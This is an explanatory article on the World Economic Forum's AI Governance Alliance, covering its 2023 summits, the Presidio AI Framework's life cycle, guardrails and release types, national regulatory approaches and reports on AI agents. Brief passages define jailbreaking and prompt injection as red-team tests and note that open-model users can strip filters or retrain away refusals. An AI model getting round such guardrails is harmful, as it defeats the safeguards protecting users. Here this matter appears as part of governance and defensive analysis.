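# The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance: origins, the Presidio AI Framework and later reports

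## How the Alliance came about, 2017 to 2023

The AI Governance Alliance is a group of companies, governments, academics and civil society organisations that gives guidance on building, using and regulating generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, launched it in June 2023. The Forum now calls it the AI Global Alliance, and both names are shortened to AIGA. As a Forum initiative, it has no more formal power than the Forum has.

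### The Forum and its technology centre

Klaus Schwab founded the World Economic Forum in 1971. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) describes it as an independent, not-for-profit organisation that convenes leaders from business, government, academia and civil society and publishes what it learns from them. The Forum calls this approach "multistakeholder", meaning that all of these groups take part, instead of governments alone.

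Most of the Forum's money comes from its members and partners, which are mainly large companies. According to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), its revenue was 411.1 million Swiss francs in the year to June 2023, when the Alliance began. Partnership and membership payments supplied 264.4 million, or 64%. Another 37.9 million came from participation fees and 50.5 million from restricted funds, which are donations given for a specific purpose. Two years later revenue had grown to 468.5 million francs, and 61% of it still came from partnerships and membership. The Forum had 925 partner companies then, and it reported a record 973 partners in September 2026.

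The Forum can bring ministers and chief executives together and publish what they agree on, but it has no power to pass laws, license products, or inspect or fine companies. The Alliance's recommendations therefore take effect only if a government or company chooses to adopt them.

The Alliance began inside the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a separate and much broader unit of the Forum. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is Schwab's name for the current wave of new technologies, which he expected to disrupt almost every industry. The Forum announced the Centre in October 2016 and opened it in San Francisco in March 2017. Devex's *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank' on the technological revolution* described its aim as maximising the benefits of these technologies and minimising their risks. Besides AI, its subjects included precision medicine, blockchain, civilian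 drones, autonomous vehicles, 3D printing and ocean health, according to the World Economic Forum's *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016). Fortune's *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016) reported plans for 50 to 60 people to work on about ten projects. By mid-2025 the Centre had become a network of 22 centres around the world.

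### The Global AI Action Alliance of 2021

The Forum had tried to bring companies and governments together on AI before the Alliance. In 2019 it created a Global AI Council to steer its AI work, with members such as Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber and Brad Smith of Microsoft, as VentureBeat reported. On 28 January 2021 it launched a larger body, the Global AI Action Alliance, with over 100 companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and academics.

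The World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) states that the alliance's purpose is to speed the adoption of "inclusive, trusted, and transparent AI". According to the fact sheet, more than 175 organisations had already proposed ethical principles for AI, but these still had to be put into practice. Members were to share tools, try out new approaches and spread the ones that worked.

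Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that funds data and AI projects, co-chaired the steering committee. The committee also included the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation. IBM offered members consulting help and its internal procedures for reviewing AI projects. The McGovern Foundation provided the funding. On the same day, it announced a $40 million commitment to data and AI, of which $500,000 was for the Action Alliance, according to VentureBeat.

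The co-chairs wanted somewhat different things from it. Krishna saw a lack of trust as the main obstacle to the economic value of AI and called for regulation in proportion to risk. Dhar worried that AI was "in too few hands to shape our common future", as Cheney (2021) reported in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*. Dhar also set concrete projects within the first year as a test of success.

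The fate of the Action Alliance is less clear. When the World Economic Forum (2023) announced the AI Governance Alliance two and a half years later, it did not mention the older body and traced the new one to a summit held that spring. Neither Krishna nor Dhar is listed as a contributor to that summit's recommendations, though three IBM employees are. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who had led the Forum's AI work in 2021, is also listed, but as head of a different organisation, the Centre for Trustworthy Technology. Most likely, the Action Alliance lapsed and the Forum started again with a new subject and new people. Nothing in the launch announcement suggests that anyone had checked the results of the first alliance before starting the second.

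### The April 2023 summit and the Presidio Recommendations

The new subject was generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and gained a million users within five days; a year later, the World Economic Forum (2023) put the number at over 180 million. Jeremy Jurgens, the managing director in charge of the Centre, set out the Forum's reasoning in *We must come together to ensure an AI future that works for all*, an article on the Alliance's launch. He cited job losses, malicious use, models out of line with human values and a widening gap between countries with and without the technology. Jurgens called the proposals from governments and bodies such as the OECD and the G7 promising but insufficient, because the technology was moving too fast and spreading too widely for governments and these bodies to handle without the companies.

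From 26 to 28 April 2023 the Forum and AI Commons, a partner organisation, held "Responsible AI Leadership: A Global Summit on Generative AI" in San Francisco, with over 100 participants. In June the Forum published the resulting 30 recommendations as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023). The recommendations and the later Presidio AI Framework are named after the summit's venue, the Presidio, a former army post at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge that is now a park. The Centre has its offices there. Baker's *World Economic Forum Opening S.F. Center to Study Disruptive Technology* gave this location in 2016.

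Of the eight members of the summit's steering committee, three worked for Meta, two for Google and one for Sony. The other two were academics, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The wider list of contributors is more mixed, though it includes nobody from OpenAI. It has Singapore's communications minister, officials from the United States, Brazil and Denmark, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, known for his warnings about advanced AI.

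The recommendations fall under three themes of unequal weight. Sixteen concern responsible development and release, five concern open innovation and international collaboration, and nine concern social progress. Most are a short paragraph long and address a broad class of reader, such as "AI developers" or "policy-makers". A few are specific enough to show what following them would involve:

- **Use-specific testing (no. 5).** Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The recommendation is to add tests for the particular task. A model that does well on a general medical exam may still fail at summarising one hospital's discharge letters, and only a test on such letters would reveal it.
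- **Red teaming (no. 6).** A red team is a group that attacks a system on purpose in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The summit wanted this work to run from the design of a model to its release, with people of varied backgrounds on the team, since testers tend to look for the failures that they can imagine.
- **Traceability (nos. 9 and 10).** Developers should be able to show where a model's data came from and how they trained it, and companies should document the origin of AI-generated content so that readers can tell it from human work.
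- **Step-by-step review (no. 13).** Policy-makers and businesses should check AI products before and after release, in the manner of clinical trials or car manufacturing, with an independent auditor or an international agency in charge. Certification or licensing "could be used".
- **Data for neglected languages (no. 30).** Governments and companies should pay for curated datasets and models in languages that AI serves badly, and draw on local speakers to build them.

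Of the 30 recommendations, number 13 goes furthest. It calls for a licensing system with an outside auditor, which would give someone the power to keep a model off the market. Few governments had that power at the time, and this was the recommendation the Forum was least able to carry out itself. None of the 30 sets a deadline or a threshold, so it would be difficult to tell afterwards whether anyone had complied.

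Some of the recommendations are also in tension. Recommendations 18 and 19 call for an open registry of source code and models and for the sharing of both, within responsible limits. Under recommendation 7, developers should release models "without compromising safety". The list gives no guidance for a developer who believes that sharing a model would itself be unsafe, and participants at the next summit argued about that case.

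### The launch of 15 June 2023

The World Economic Forum's main goal for the Alliance was to draw up practical advice on how to design, build and release generative AI responsibly, and to put that advice into effect. The Forum divided the work into three tracks, which Jurgens explained in more detail.

The "safe systems and technologies" track covered technical work, including shared terms, benchmarks, traceability and evaluation methods. The "sustainable applications and transformation" track was for organisations that adopt AI, whose leaders needed to learn how to use it well and limit its risks. In the "resilient governance and regulation" track, the Alliance was to work with policy-makers on ethical frameworks and regulatory measures, and to look for approaches that different countries could share.

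Executives of four technology companies gave statements for the announcement. Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted a place where industry, governments and civil society could work out how to govern AI at the pace of technological change. Kent Walker of Google looked forward to working with governments and civil society on "21st-century frameworks for 21st-century technologies", and spoke of opportunity and security as well as responsibility. Nick Clegg of Meta did not want powerful technologies to be developed only behind closed doors in Silicon Valley. He hoped the Alliance would bring new voices into the debate and produce guardrails to keep people safe. Gary Cohn of IBM saw a chance to create ethical guardrails and policy frameworks, and offered IBM's expertise.

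All four wanted to take part in discussions of future rules, but none named a rule that their company would accept. The World Economic Forum printed these statements under the heading "Alliance's Views" and included none from a government, university or civil society group. This selection shows whose endorsement the Forum thought worth displaying, though a press release is weak evidence of who controls an organisation.

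### The November 2023 summit

Five months later the Alliance had over 200 members, according to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*. The Forum's second meeting, the *AI Governance Summit* (2023), ran from 13 to 15 November in San Francisco, partly in the tower of the software company Salesforce, whose chief executive sits on the Forum's board of trustees. More than 200 people attended. The speakers included staff of OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the model developer Cohere, as well as the head of the Dubai Future Foundation, a Chinese professor of public policy and the head of an American civil liberties group.

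In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2023), Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, presented the summit as a response to recent government activity on AI. In October the US president had signed an executive order on AI and the G7 had issued a code of conduct for developers. Shortly afterwards, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for cooperation on the risks of AI.

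The World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023) reported that participants in San Francisco had called for a robust international governance framework, with adaptable regulation and harmonised standards. They also wanted wider access to data, cloud services, computing power and training, so that countries unable to build their own models could share in the benefits.

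They disagreed about open-source models. In this debate, the term means models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so that anyone can copy and run the model. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, defended open-source models in a session recorded in the World Economic Forum's *State of Generative AI* (2023). He compared AI to electricity, a general technology that is harmful only in particular applications. He thought regulators should regulate applications such as medical devices and lending systems, where they know what to check. He argued that rules on the underlying models slow down every use, including harmless ones, and favour incumbents, because a company with a billion users can afford to comply and a start-up cannot.

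Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research laboratory, came from the same open-source tradition and agreed about its value. But her team was preparing to publish the weights of a multilingual model, and once it did, it could no longer see where people used the model. Hooker wanted to move past the choice between open and closed and look for ways to trace models, though she admitted that this was a very hard technical problem. Pilar Manchón of Google likewise thought that the answer depended on what a developer releases, when, and with how much control. Peter Hallinan of Amazon said that nobody can guarantee that an open image generator will watermark its pictures, but that outside researchers can study an open model and so make the whole field safer.

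Ng and Hooker disagree about whether openness reduces risk, because more people can find a model's flaws, or increases it, because a released model cannot be recalled. The answer may differ from one model to another, which is a reason against a single rule for all of them.

Ng's view on regulating applications had more support. Brookings' *The future of the world is intelligent* (2023), a participant's account, lists it among the summit's five main lessons. Hallinan argued that "safe enough" has no meaning until someone specifies a narrow use, since face recognition needs different tests for finding a missing child than for supervising an exam. Manchón agreed with nearly all of this but raised the practical objection that law moves slowly, AI has millions of uses, and a judge faced with a new one would have no precedent.

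The participants also differed over which harms to put first. In a panel transcribed by the World Economic Forum (2023), David Robinson of OpenAI described the company's work on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and on keeping control of systems smarter than people. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, responded by pointing to harms already under way, such as hiring software that reproduces past discrimination, police use of face recognition and political deepfakes. She said companies and governments could act on these at once, without waiting for safety research institutes. Robinson answered that both kinds of risk were essential. Hooker, in the other session, thought the dispute partly irrelevant, since both kinds require better tools for auditing models. She added that two of her fellow panellists might define red teaming entirely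 differently. Five months earlier, the Presidio Recommendations had asked for precise shared terms in their first item and for red teams in their sixth.

The Forum took no side on open models and asked for clear definitions and careful thought about benefits and drawbacks. Khalfan Belhoul of the Dubai Future Foundation, a partner of the Forum, told the World Economic Forum that critics often dismiss large gatherings as talk without action, and that the Alliance should start with a tangible pilot project in one sector. The Alliance's next step was to publish its first three papers, which the World Economic Forum (2024) released on 18 January 2024. One of them contained the Presidio AI Framework.

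## The Presidio AI Framework of January 2024

The Presidio AI Framework is a scheme for deciding who should take which safety measures, and when, in the life of a generative AI model. The Alliance's "safe systems and technologies" track developed it with IBM Consulting, according to *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies* (Li, 2024). The Forum published it as the first of three briefing papers; the other two cover business adoption and regulation. The framework deals with foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. It is unrelated to Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source tool that finds and masks personal data in text and images.

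### Four problems

The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024) starts from four obstacles to safe generative AI. One was that nobody had a full view of how a model came about and what risks it carried, from design to everyday use. Another was that developers of the most advanced models had no common definitions of safety, of risks such as poor traceability, or of measures such as red teaming. Sara Hooker had made a similar complaint at the November summit.

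Developers agreed that they needed guardrails, the Alliance's word for any technical tool or organisational procedure meant to reduce a risk from a model. But it was unclear who was accountable for each guardrail, how well it worked and at what stage it should be applied. The last problem was access, which had divided the November summit. Publishing a model's components widens its use but may also weaken its guardrails.

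The framework has three parts, which correspond roughly to these problems. The first is a life cycle, which provides the missing overview and includes a scale of release types to address access. The second is a set of guardrails, each with its place in the cycle. The third, "shift-left", is a method for moving guardrails to an earlier stage. Definitions come from a glossary in the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024), which contains all three papers.

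### The life cycle and its actors

The cycle begins with data management, when the *model creator* (the organisation that designs, trains and releases the model) decides what to train it on. The framework sorts data by origin, such as web pages, user content or sensors, and by how freely others can access it, from public to private, with copyrighted material and data given with consent in between. This sorting serves a mainly legal purpose, since a creator usually combines several kinds of data and each raises its own problems.

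The building phase runs from design through training to performance tests and approval. In the release phase, the creator decides how much access to give others.

A *model adapter* then fits the model to a particular task. The adapter assesses the use and its risks, and selects a model and a technique for adapting it. Prompt engineering means writing better instructions for the model. Retrieval-augmented generation finds documents relevant to a question and adds passages from them to the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model through further training, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the integration phase that follows, the adapted model becomes part of an application.

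A *model user* uses the model directly through its creator's interface, while an *application user* uses an adapted model through a product. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is a model user, and a customer who asks a bank's chatbot built on the same model is an application user. The bank can add its own guardrails, but the model user depends entirely on the creator's.

The framework also has two supporting roles. Validators work for the creator or adapter and test the model. Auditors come from outside the organisation and certify the model before release. The framework is not quite consistent about this, because it defines auditors as external but ends the building phase with an "internal audit". It also leaves open whether a creator may release a model that an auditor has refused to certify.

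### Five ways to release a model

The Presidio AI Framework uses the term "access gradient" for the range of ways to release a model, from fully closed to fully open. The working group took the idea from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and distinguished five types of release.

| Release type | What outsiders get | Safety benefit | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
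| Fully closed | No access to the model, except perhaps inside an application | The creator controls all use, can protect private data and is clearly responsible | Outsiders can hardly audit the model, and few people contribute to it |
| Hosted | An interface for putting questions to the model on the creator's computers | The creator can block answers to sensitive requests and track use | Outsiders have little insight into how the model reaches its answers |
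| API (application programming interface) | A connection through which their own software can use the model for set tasks | The creator keeps control, while researchers and adapters can look for weaknesses | Transparency is limited, yet attackers can still infer details of the model |
| Downloadable | A copy to run on their own computers, without some components, such as the training data | Adapters and users can examine the model and modify it | People can bypass guardrails, and the creator has difficulty tracking use |
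| Fully open | Everything, including weights, code, data and documentation | Anyone can audit the model and improve its safety | Misuse is more likely, and it is unclear who is accountable |

Under the framework, many models that people call open-source count only as downloadable, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data.

As at the November summit, the Forum took no side on how open AI models should be. The working group warned that deepfakes, misinformation and the creation of biologically harmful compounds may be more likely with more open models without vigilant oversight. It acknowledged that such oversight is difficult because creators struggle to monitor a model once people have downloaded it.

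The paper's table lists access to the weights as a danger of fully open models, but anyone who runs a downloadable model already has the weights. The biggest step on the scale for safety is therefore the one from API access to download, because the creator cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

### Six guardrails

Guardrails can be technical, such as an automatic filter, or procedural, such as a rule that someone must follow. The working group thought most systems need both. To save space, it described only two guardrails for each of three phases.

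For the model-building phase, the Presidio AI Framework recommends that red teaming start early, during fine-tuning and validation. Red teams should try jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text it processes). They should also check whether the model invents facts, produces toxic content or reveals personal information. The framework acknowledges that red teaming works for known weaknesses but may miss unknown ones, especially before a model has many users.

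In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers for safety, relevance and coherence. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict what the raters prefer. They then adjust the main model so that its answers score well with the reward model, and repeat the process. This can introduce new biases into the main model, and the data raise privacy and security concerns. In newer versions of both methods, a language model writes the attacks or gives the feedback, which saves a lot of time but may introduce weaknesses that nobody has fully identified.

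**Release.** Transparent documentation records the choices behind a model and its data, for example in a "model card", a standard summary of the model's purpose and performance. The group recommended separate templates for different readers, such as business owners and auditors, and a named person to collect the facts at every phase. The two difficulties it found were working out which facts are useful and deciding how much a company must disclose when some information is proprietary.

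Use restrictions limit a model to its intended purposes. A creator can write them into the licence, track users, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and filter out harmful prompts and answers. For a downloadable model, the creator has to rely mostly on the licence. The group saw a need for common licence standards and better filtering tools.

**Adaptation.** A model drifts when its output moves away from what its operators expect, for instance because its input data have changed. To detect drift, the adapter measures performance at the start, repeats the measurement regularly and has a plan for responding to a decline. Drift detection is the only one of the six for which the group listed no limits, though the adapter will notice only the kinds of decline that it measures.

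Watermarking adds a hidden pattern to a model's output so that software can later recognise it. In text, for example, a program can make the model slightly favour certain words, and a detector checks whether those words occur more often than expected by chance. The group thought watermarks were useful for attribution and for deterring mass-produced misleading content, but conceded that people can remove them or paraphrase the text.

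### Shifting left

In a diagram of a software project, time runs from left to right and testing traditionally comes near the right-hand end. To "shift left" is to test earlier, when mistakes are cheaper to correct. The working group had three reasons for applying this to generative AI. The organisation that adapts a model is often not the one that built it. People of very different technical skill now use powerful models and need to know more about them. And users may rely on false answers, spread disinformation or attack the model. The group proposed three moves:

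- **From release to building.** The creator adds guardrails while building the model and records facts about the model and its data along the way.
- **From adaptation and use to release.** The creator adds further guardrails at release, sets norms for use and writes documentation that lets others make informed decisions.
- **From application to adaptation.** The adapter reads that documentation, builds in guardrails for the particular use and documents them for the application user.

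The group's main example is the deletion of personal data. In some countries people can demand that an organisation delete their data from a model. A trained model does not store this data as a record that someone can erase, so the creator may have to retrain the model, at considerable cost. An adapter can try to keep the data out of the model's answers, but the group considered this difficult too. A guardrail at an earlier stage could have saved both the creator and the adapter this work.

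The paper's summary recommends guardrails "at the earliest stage possible". In the more cautious chapter on shift-left, the group asks creators and adapters to weigh how well a guardrail works at a given stage, what it costs and how far it restricts the model's creativity. The paper gives no figures for costs or savings, so the economic argument for early guardrails rests on the comparison with software.

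That comparison is limited because a programmer usually knows what a program is for, while the creator of a foundation model cannot foresee every use. If safety depends on the use, as Peter Hallinan argued at the November summit, adapters will always have to do some of the safety work themselves.

### An invented example: a hospital's letters

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft letters to patients after their appointments. It chooses a downloadable model so that patient records stay on its own computers. (The hospital, the company and all the figures in this example are invented.)

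The creator is a software company. In the data management phase, it gathers web pages, including forum posts where people describe their illnesses under their own names. In the building phase, its red team tries to make the model repeat such details, and its raters rank sample answers. Few of the raters are doctors, so they tend to favour letters that read well, whether or not the dose is right. The company's validators test the model, and an outside auditor certifies it. At release, the company publishes the weights but withholds the training data. Its documentation warns of errors with drug names, and the licence forbids medical use unless a clinician checks the output.

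The hospital's IT department is the adapter. It lists what could go wrong, such as a wrong dose or a letter that contains another patient's details, and chooses a technique. Fine-tuning on 20,000 old letters would teach the model the hospital's style, but the model might also memorise their contents, and the hospital would then have its own problem with deleting data. The department therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, which puts the relevant part of one patient's record into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Hospital doctors act as validators and check 500 drafts.

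In the integration phase, the department adds the model to the records system. A doctor, the application user, presses a button to generate a draft letter, then corrects and signs it. The department watches for drift by tracking the share of drafts that need a factual correction. One month the share rises from 4% to 9%, and staff discover that the pharmacy has changed its abbreviations. The department doesn't use a watermark because a doctor signs every letter.

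All three shift-left moves occur in this example. The company tests for leaks of personal data while building, before it settles the terms of release. At release, it documents the trouble with drug names so that the hospital does not have to discover it. The hospital builds an automatic dose check during adaptation instead of relying on a tired doctor to catch every error. But if that doctor pastes a record into a public chatbot to save time, they become a model user, and none of the hospital's guardrails apply.

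The framework's four actors are all people or organisations that build or use the model, so they don't include the patient, whom a wrong dose would harm most. The framework also doesn't set an acceptable error rate for the hospital to apply.

### Weaknesses of the framework

Validators and auditors are supposed to test models "against defined metrics", but the working group defined none. It set no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release and gave nobody the power to enforce anything. The Presidio Recommendations had at least raised the possibility of licensing. In its summary on the *AI Governance Alliance* page for the series, the World Economic Forum looks forward to innovation "coupled with stringent safety measures", but the framework does not require anyone to adopt such measures.

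In its defence, the paper was a 15-page briefing and described its guardrails as "by no means exhaustive". People also have to agree on who does what before they can hold anyone to a standard. But the Alliance has since become more sceptical of voluntary schemes. In the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), its governance track examined a G7 code of conduct for AI developers and concluded that voluntary commitments alone do not ensure transparent and accountable practice. It suggested adding instruments that test companies' claims, such as standardised reporting. It also noted that little public evidence connects such commitments with what companies do. The criticism applies more strongly to the Presidio framework, which includes no reporting scheme.

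Another weakness is that none of the three moves reaches the data management phase at the start of the life cycle. The group placed guardrails only "from the model-building phase and onward". Building does include steps for acquiring and processing data, so a creator could filter the data there. But the two guardrails that the group described for this phase, red teaming and human feedback, both work on a model that has already learned from its data. This fits poorly with the deletion example, since someone's personal details are easiest to remove before training. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which also proposes shifting left in AI, includes a phase for collecting and processing data. It recommends research on removing dangerous material from training sets, such as papers on how to synthesise pathogens.

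Later work supports some of the limits the group admitted. *PRIME Guardrails*, a 2025 design for a faster safety filter, starts from the premise that simple keyword filters are easy to get around, while other methods are often too slow for live use or tied to one application. For red teaming, the World Economic Forum now recommends software that keeps testing a system as risks change, not just a round of tests before release. Downloadable and open models pose a more basic problem, because whoever runs the model can leave out the filter, switch off the watermarking code, or retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. There is also a newer argument for fixing faults early. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), many of a company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, may share one foundation model, so a single flaw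 in that model can affect them all at once.

### The promised checklist

The working group promised to follow the framework with a fuller list of guardrails and a checklist for applying it across the AI life cycle. It also planned to study experimental techniques such as BarrierNet, a layer added to a neural network to guarantee safe behaviour.

Neither sequel seems to have appeared. In November 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*, which lists the Alliance's publications, included no such title. The track that wrote the framework now works on AI agents, and its page, *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities*, lists one publication, the 2026 report on agents.

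That report includes a table that is the nearest thing to a checklist. For each step in authorising an agent, it lists an owner, the criteria for completing the step and the evidence required. For instance, before an agent goes live, engineers must have tested that they can pause it, revoke its permissions and undo its changes. The Presidio framework has nothing as specific. But the table is for organisations that deploy agents, and it would not help a creator decide whether to release a foundation model, or in what form.

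Many of the same people contributed to the framework and to the track's later work on agents, but neither the 2026 report nor its predecessor, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), cites the framework in its endnotes. The 2026 report traces its series back to a 2024 primer on agents. Most likely the group moved on to agents before it finished the framework.

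## Reports on regulation, AI agents and business adoption, 2024 to 2026

The Alliance published the Presidio AI Framework in January 2024 alongside two other papers, one on regulation and one on business adoption. It has since published more reports on regulation, a series on AI agents and a growing number of reports on how companies and countries can profit from AI. A knowledge partner, usually a consultancy that supplies staff and analysis, worked on most of them.

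### Four ways to regulate AI

The World Economic Forum's paper on regulation, *Generative AI Governance* (2024), sorts national policies into four approaches and gives one example of each. The consultancy Accenture was the paper's knowledge partner.

| Approach | How it works | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Duties depend on how much harm a system could cause | European Union: AI Act | The burden is in proportion to the risk | Assessing risks is complex, and newcomers may struggle to enter high-risk markets |
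| Rules-based | The state lays down detailed requirements | China: interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Authorities can enforce the rules consistently | Rigid rules can raise the cost of compliance |
| Principles-based | The state sets general principles, and organisations decide how to apply them | Canada: voluntary code of conduct, 2023 | Principles adapt easily to new technology | Organisations may read them differently, and enforcement is impractical |
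| Outcomes-based | The state names a measurable result and leaves the method open | Japan: governance guidelines, 2022 | Compliance can be cheap | The outcomes may be vague, and nobody may be clearly accountable |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A risk-based law might class hiring as a sensitive use and require more checks than it would for a spelling tool. Detailed rules might prescribe which records the company must keep. Under a principle such as fairness, the company would have to work out what fairness requires. An outcomes-based regulator might limit the gap in error rates between men and women and let the company decide how to stay within it.

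The working group acknowledged that countries mix these approaches in practice. Canada, for example, was also drafting an AI law at the time. The group worried most that national systems would become incompatible, creating prohibitive costs for companies operating in several countries. It recommended shared technical standards and more "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. It also noted the objection that standards can shift regulatory power from governments to private actors.

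### Two disputes

The group also described two disputes familiar from the November summit. One is whether policy-makers should concentrate on existential risk (a threat to humanity as a whole) or on harms already under way. Those who put existential risk first argue that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. Critics consider this speculative and fear that focusing on it draws money and regulators' attention away from harms that scientists have already documented, many of which fall on marginalised people.

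Some critics go further and argue that addressing known harms will also address long-term risks. Much of the dispute depends on whether this is true. It may be true of the auditing tools that Sara Hooker called for, but a rule against biased hiring software would do little to keep a very capable system under control. The group noted that traditional policy goals may not cover long-term risks. Its members had quite different priorities. They included Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published a statement on existential risk, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had argued at the summit for focusing on present harms.

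The other dispute is over open and closed models. Besides the safety arguments, the World Economic Forum listed economic ones: open models stimulate competition, closed models protect a company's intellectual property, and having only closed models would concentrate knowledge and power in a few rich organisations on which everyone else would depend. The Forum did not take sides in either dispute.

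### The case for including the Global South

The group was more definite about the Global South, by which it meant under-represented countries in regions such as sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the South Pacific. It identified four gaps:

- **Infrastructure.** Only a few industry laboratories can afford the computing power needed to develop generative models.
- **Data.** Developers train the main models largely on data from North America, Europe and China.
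- **Talent.** Students often lack access to the education and mentoring they would need to build such systems.
- **Governance.** Of 193 countries in a 2023 study, 114 had no national AI strategy, and almost all of these were in the Global South.

North America, the European Union and China accounted for 46% of work on AI policy and governance frameworks, compared with 5.7% for Latin America and 2.4% for Africa. The group warned that developing countries could be left supplying low-level digital labour or only buying the finished products. It also made the practical argument to richer countries that governments may ignore international standards they had no part in writing.

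The group therefore wanted these countries to share in governing AI rather than only be consulted. But it did not work out who would pay for the computing power or which institutions would have to give up influence.

### Existing law first

The same track developed its advice in *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in October 2024, again with Accenture. By then the EU's AI Act was in effect, and many other governments were deciding whether to write their own laws. The report's three "pillars" are "harness past", "build present" and "plan future".

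Under "harness past", governments should examine existing laws, such as copyright law, and existing regulators before they create new ones. They should look for gaps, conflicts between laws, unclear responsibilities, and authorities that lack the staff or powers to enforce the rules.

Developers train generative models on huge numbers of texts and images, many of them under copyright. Several jurisdictions, including Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the EU, already have copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections to find patterns. A government following the report would first ask whether its exception covers training a generative model. If it has no such exception, it would ask whether training counts as "fair use" or "fair dealing", the usual defences against infringement claims. It would need a new rule only if the answer remained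 unclear.

Supporters of licensing regard scraping without payment as unlawful copying that reduces competition. AI developers argue that compulsory payment would hold back their models and deter investors. They also argue that it would reduce competition, presumably because only the richest firms could pay. The World Economic Forum asked governments to clarify the law and discussed systems that let creators opt in or out of training, but it did not take a side.

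Starting with existing law avoids duplication and uses regulators who know their fields, but it can be slow. In the copyright example, the working group expected that judges might decide case by case, according to a product's features or how closely its output resembles the training data. Creators and developers could then wait years for an answer that a new statute would give at once.

The group also favored existing institutions for regulation, advising governments to consider widening the remit of a body such as a data protection authority before creating an AI agency. Some people want a central agency for the most capable models. Others think companies could capture such an agency more easily, and that it would understand hospitals or banks less well than their own regulators do.

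"Build present" covers the roles of companies, universities and civil society. It recommends that governments fund civil society groups to do their own assessments of AI's effects, since these groups often lack the tools and data to check what companies report. It also recommends that governments encourage companies to adopt existing frameworks, such as the Presidio AI Framework or the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

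"Plan future" is about keeping up with the technology. For example, governments should train procurement officials to test the capabilities of AI products. Governments should also watch for new developments, including systems of several AI agents that pursue goals with little supervision. In these systems, one agent's error can cause a chain of failures.

### What kind of agent?

The Alliance's technical track covered AI agents in three reports, all with the consultancy Capgemini. Companies were already interested in agents, and Whiting cited a Deloitte forecast in *The rise of ‘AI agents’* that half of the companies using generative AI would have launched them by 2027.

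The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2024), a primer from December of that year, defines an agent as something that senses its environment and acts on it. It divides agents by how they choose their actions:

- A *simple reflex* agent follows fixed rules, like a spam filter that looks for certain words.
- A *model-based reflex* agent also keeps a record of what it has observed, like a smart thermostat.
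- A *goal-based* agent plans ahead, like a chess program.
- A *utility-based* agent scores possible outcomes and weighs conflicting aims, like a self-driving car that has to balance speed, safety and comfort.

This scheme explains how agents developed, but it does not help a manager decide how much to trust one. A chess program, for example, plans further ahead than a thermostat but can do less damage. The primer more usefully distinguishes *autonomy*, an agent's ability to decide and act without constant human direction, from *authority*, the permissions people have given it.

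The World Economic Forum built a new classification around this difference in its November 2025 report on evaluation and governance. The classification has seven dimensions: the agent's function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and the complexity of its environment. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is a specialist with medium autonomy and low authority, because it finds its own way around the house but can only sense, move and clean. A personal assistant gains authority when its owner lets it send messages instead of just drafting them, even if the software stays the same.

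The organisation can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model, by removing permissions or restricting where the agent works. The categories are not always precise. The working group classed the vacuum cleaner as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, but added that it may follow unspecified routes.

### Testing and safeguards

The classification determines how thoroughly an organisation should test the agent. The working group did not think published benchmarks were enough, even those made for agents, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source software. Benchmark tasks are set in advance and usually have a clear answer, unlike much office work. The group proposed measuring how often the agent completes its actual task, how long it takes, what errors it makes, whether it uses its tools correctly and how it handles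 unusual cases.

Testing should happen in stages. The provider first checks basic abilities such as planning. The agent then works in a sandbox, a closed test environment that resembles the real one, then in the real workflow under close watch. It goes into full use only after it has proved reliable. The organisation uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each possible failure is, and compares these estimates with the risk it has decided to accept.

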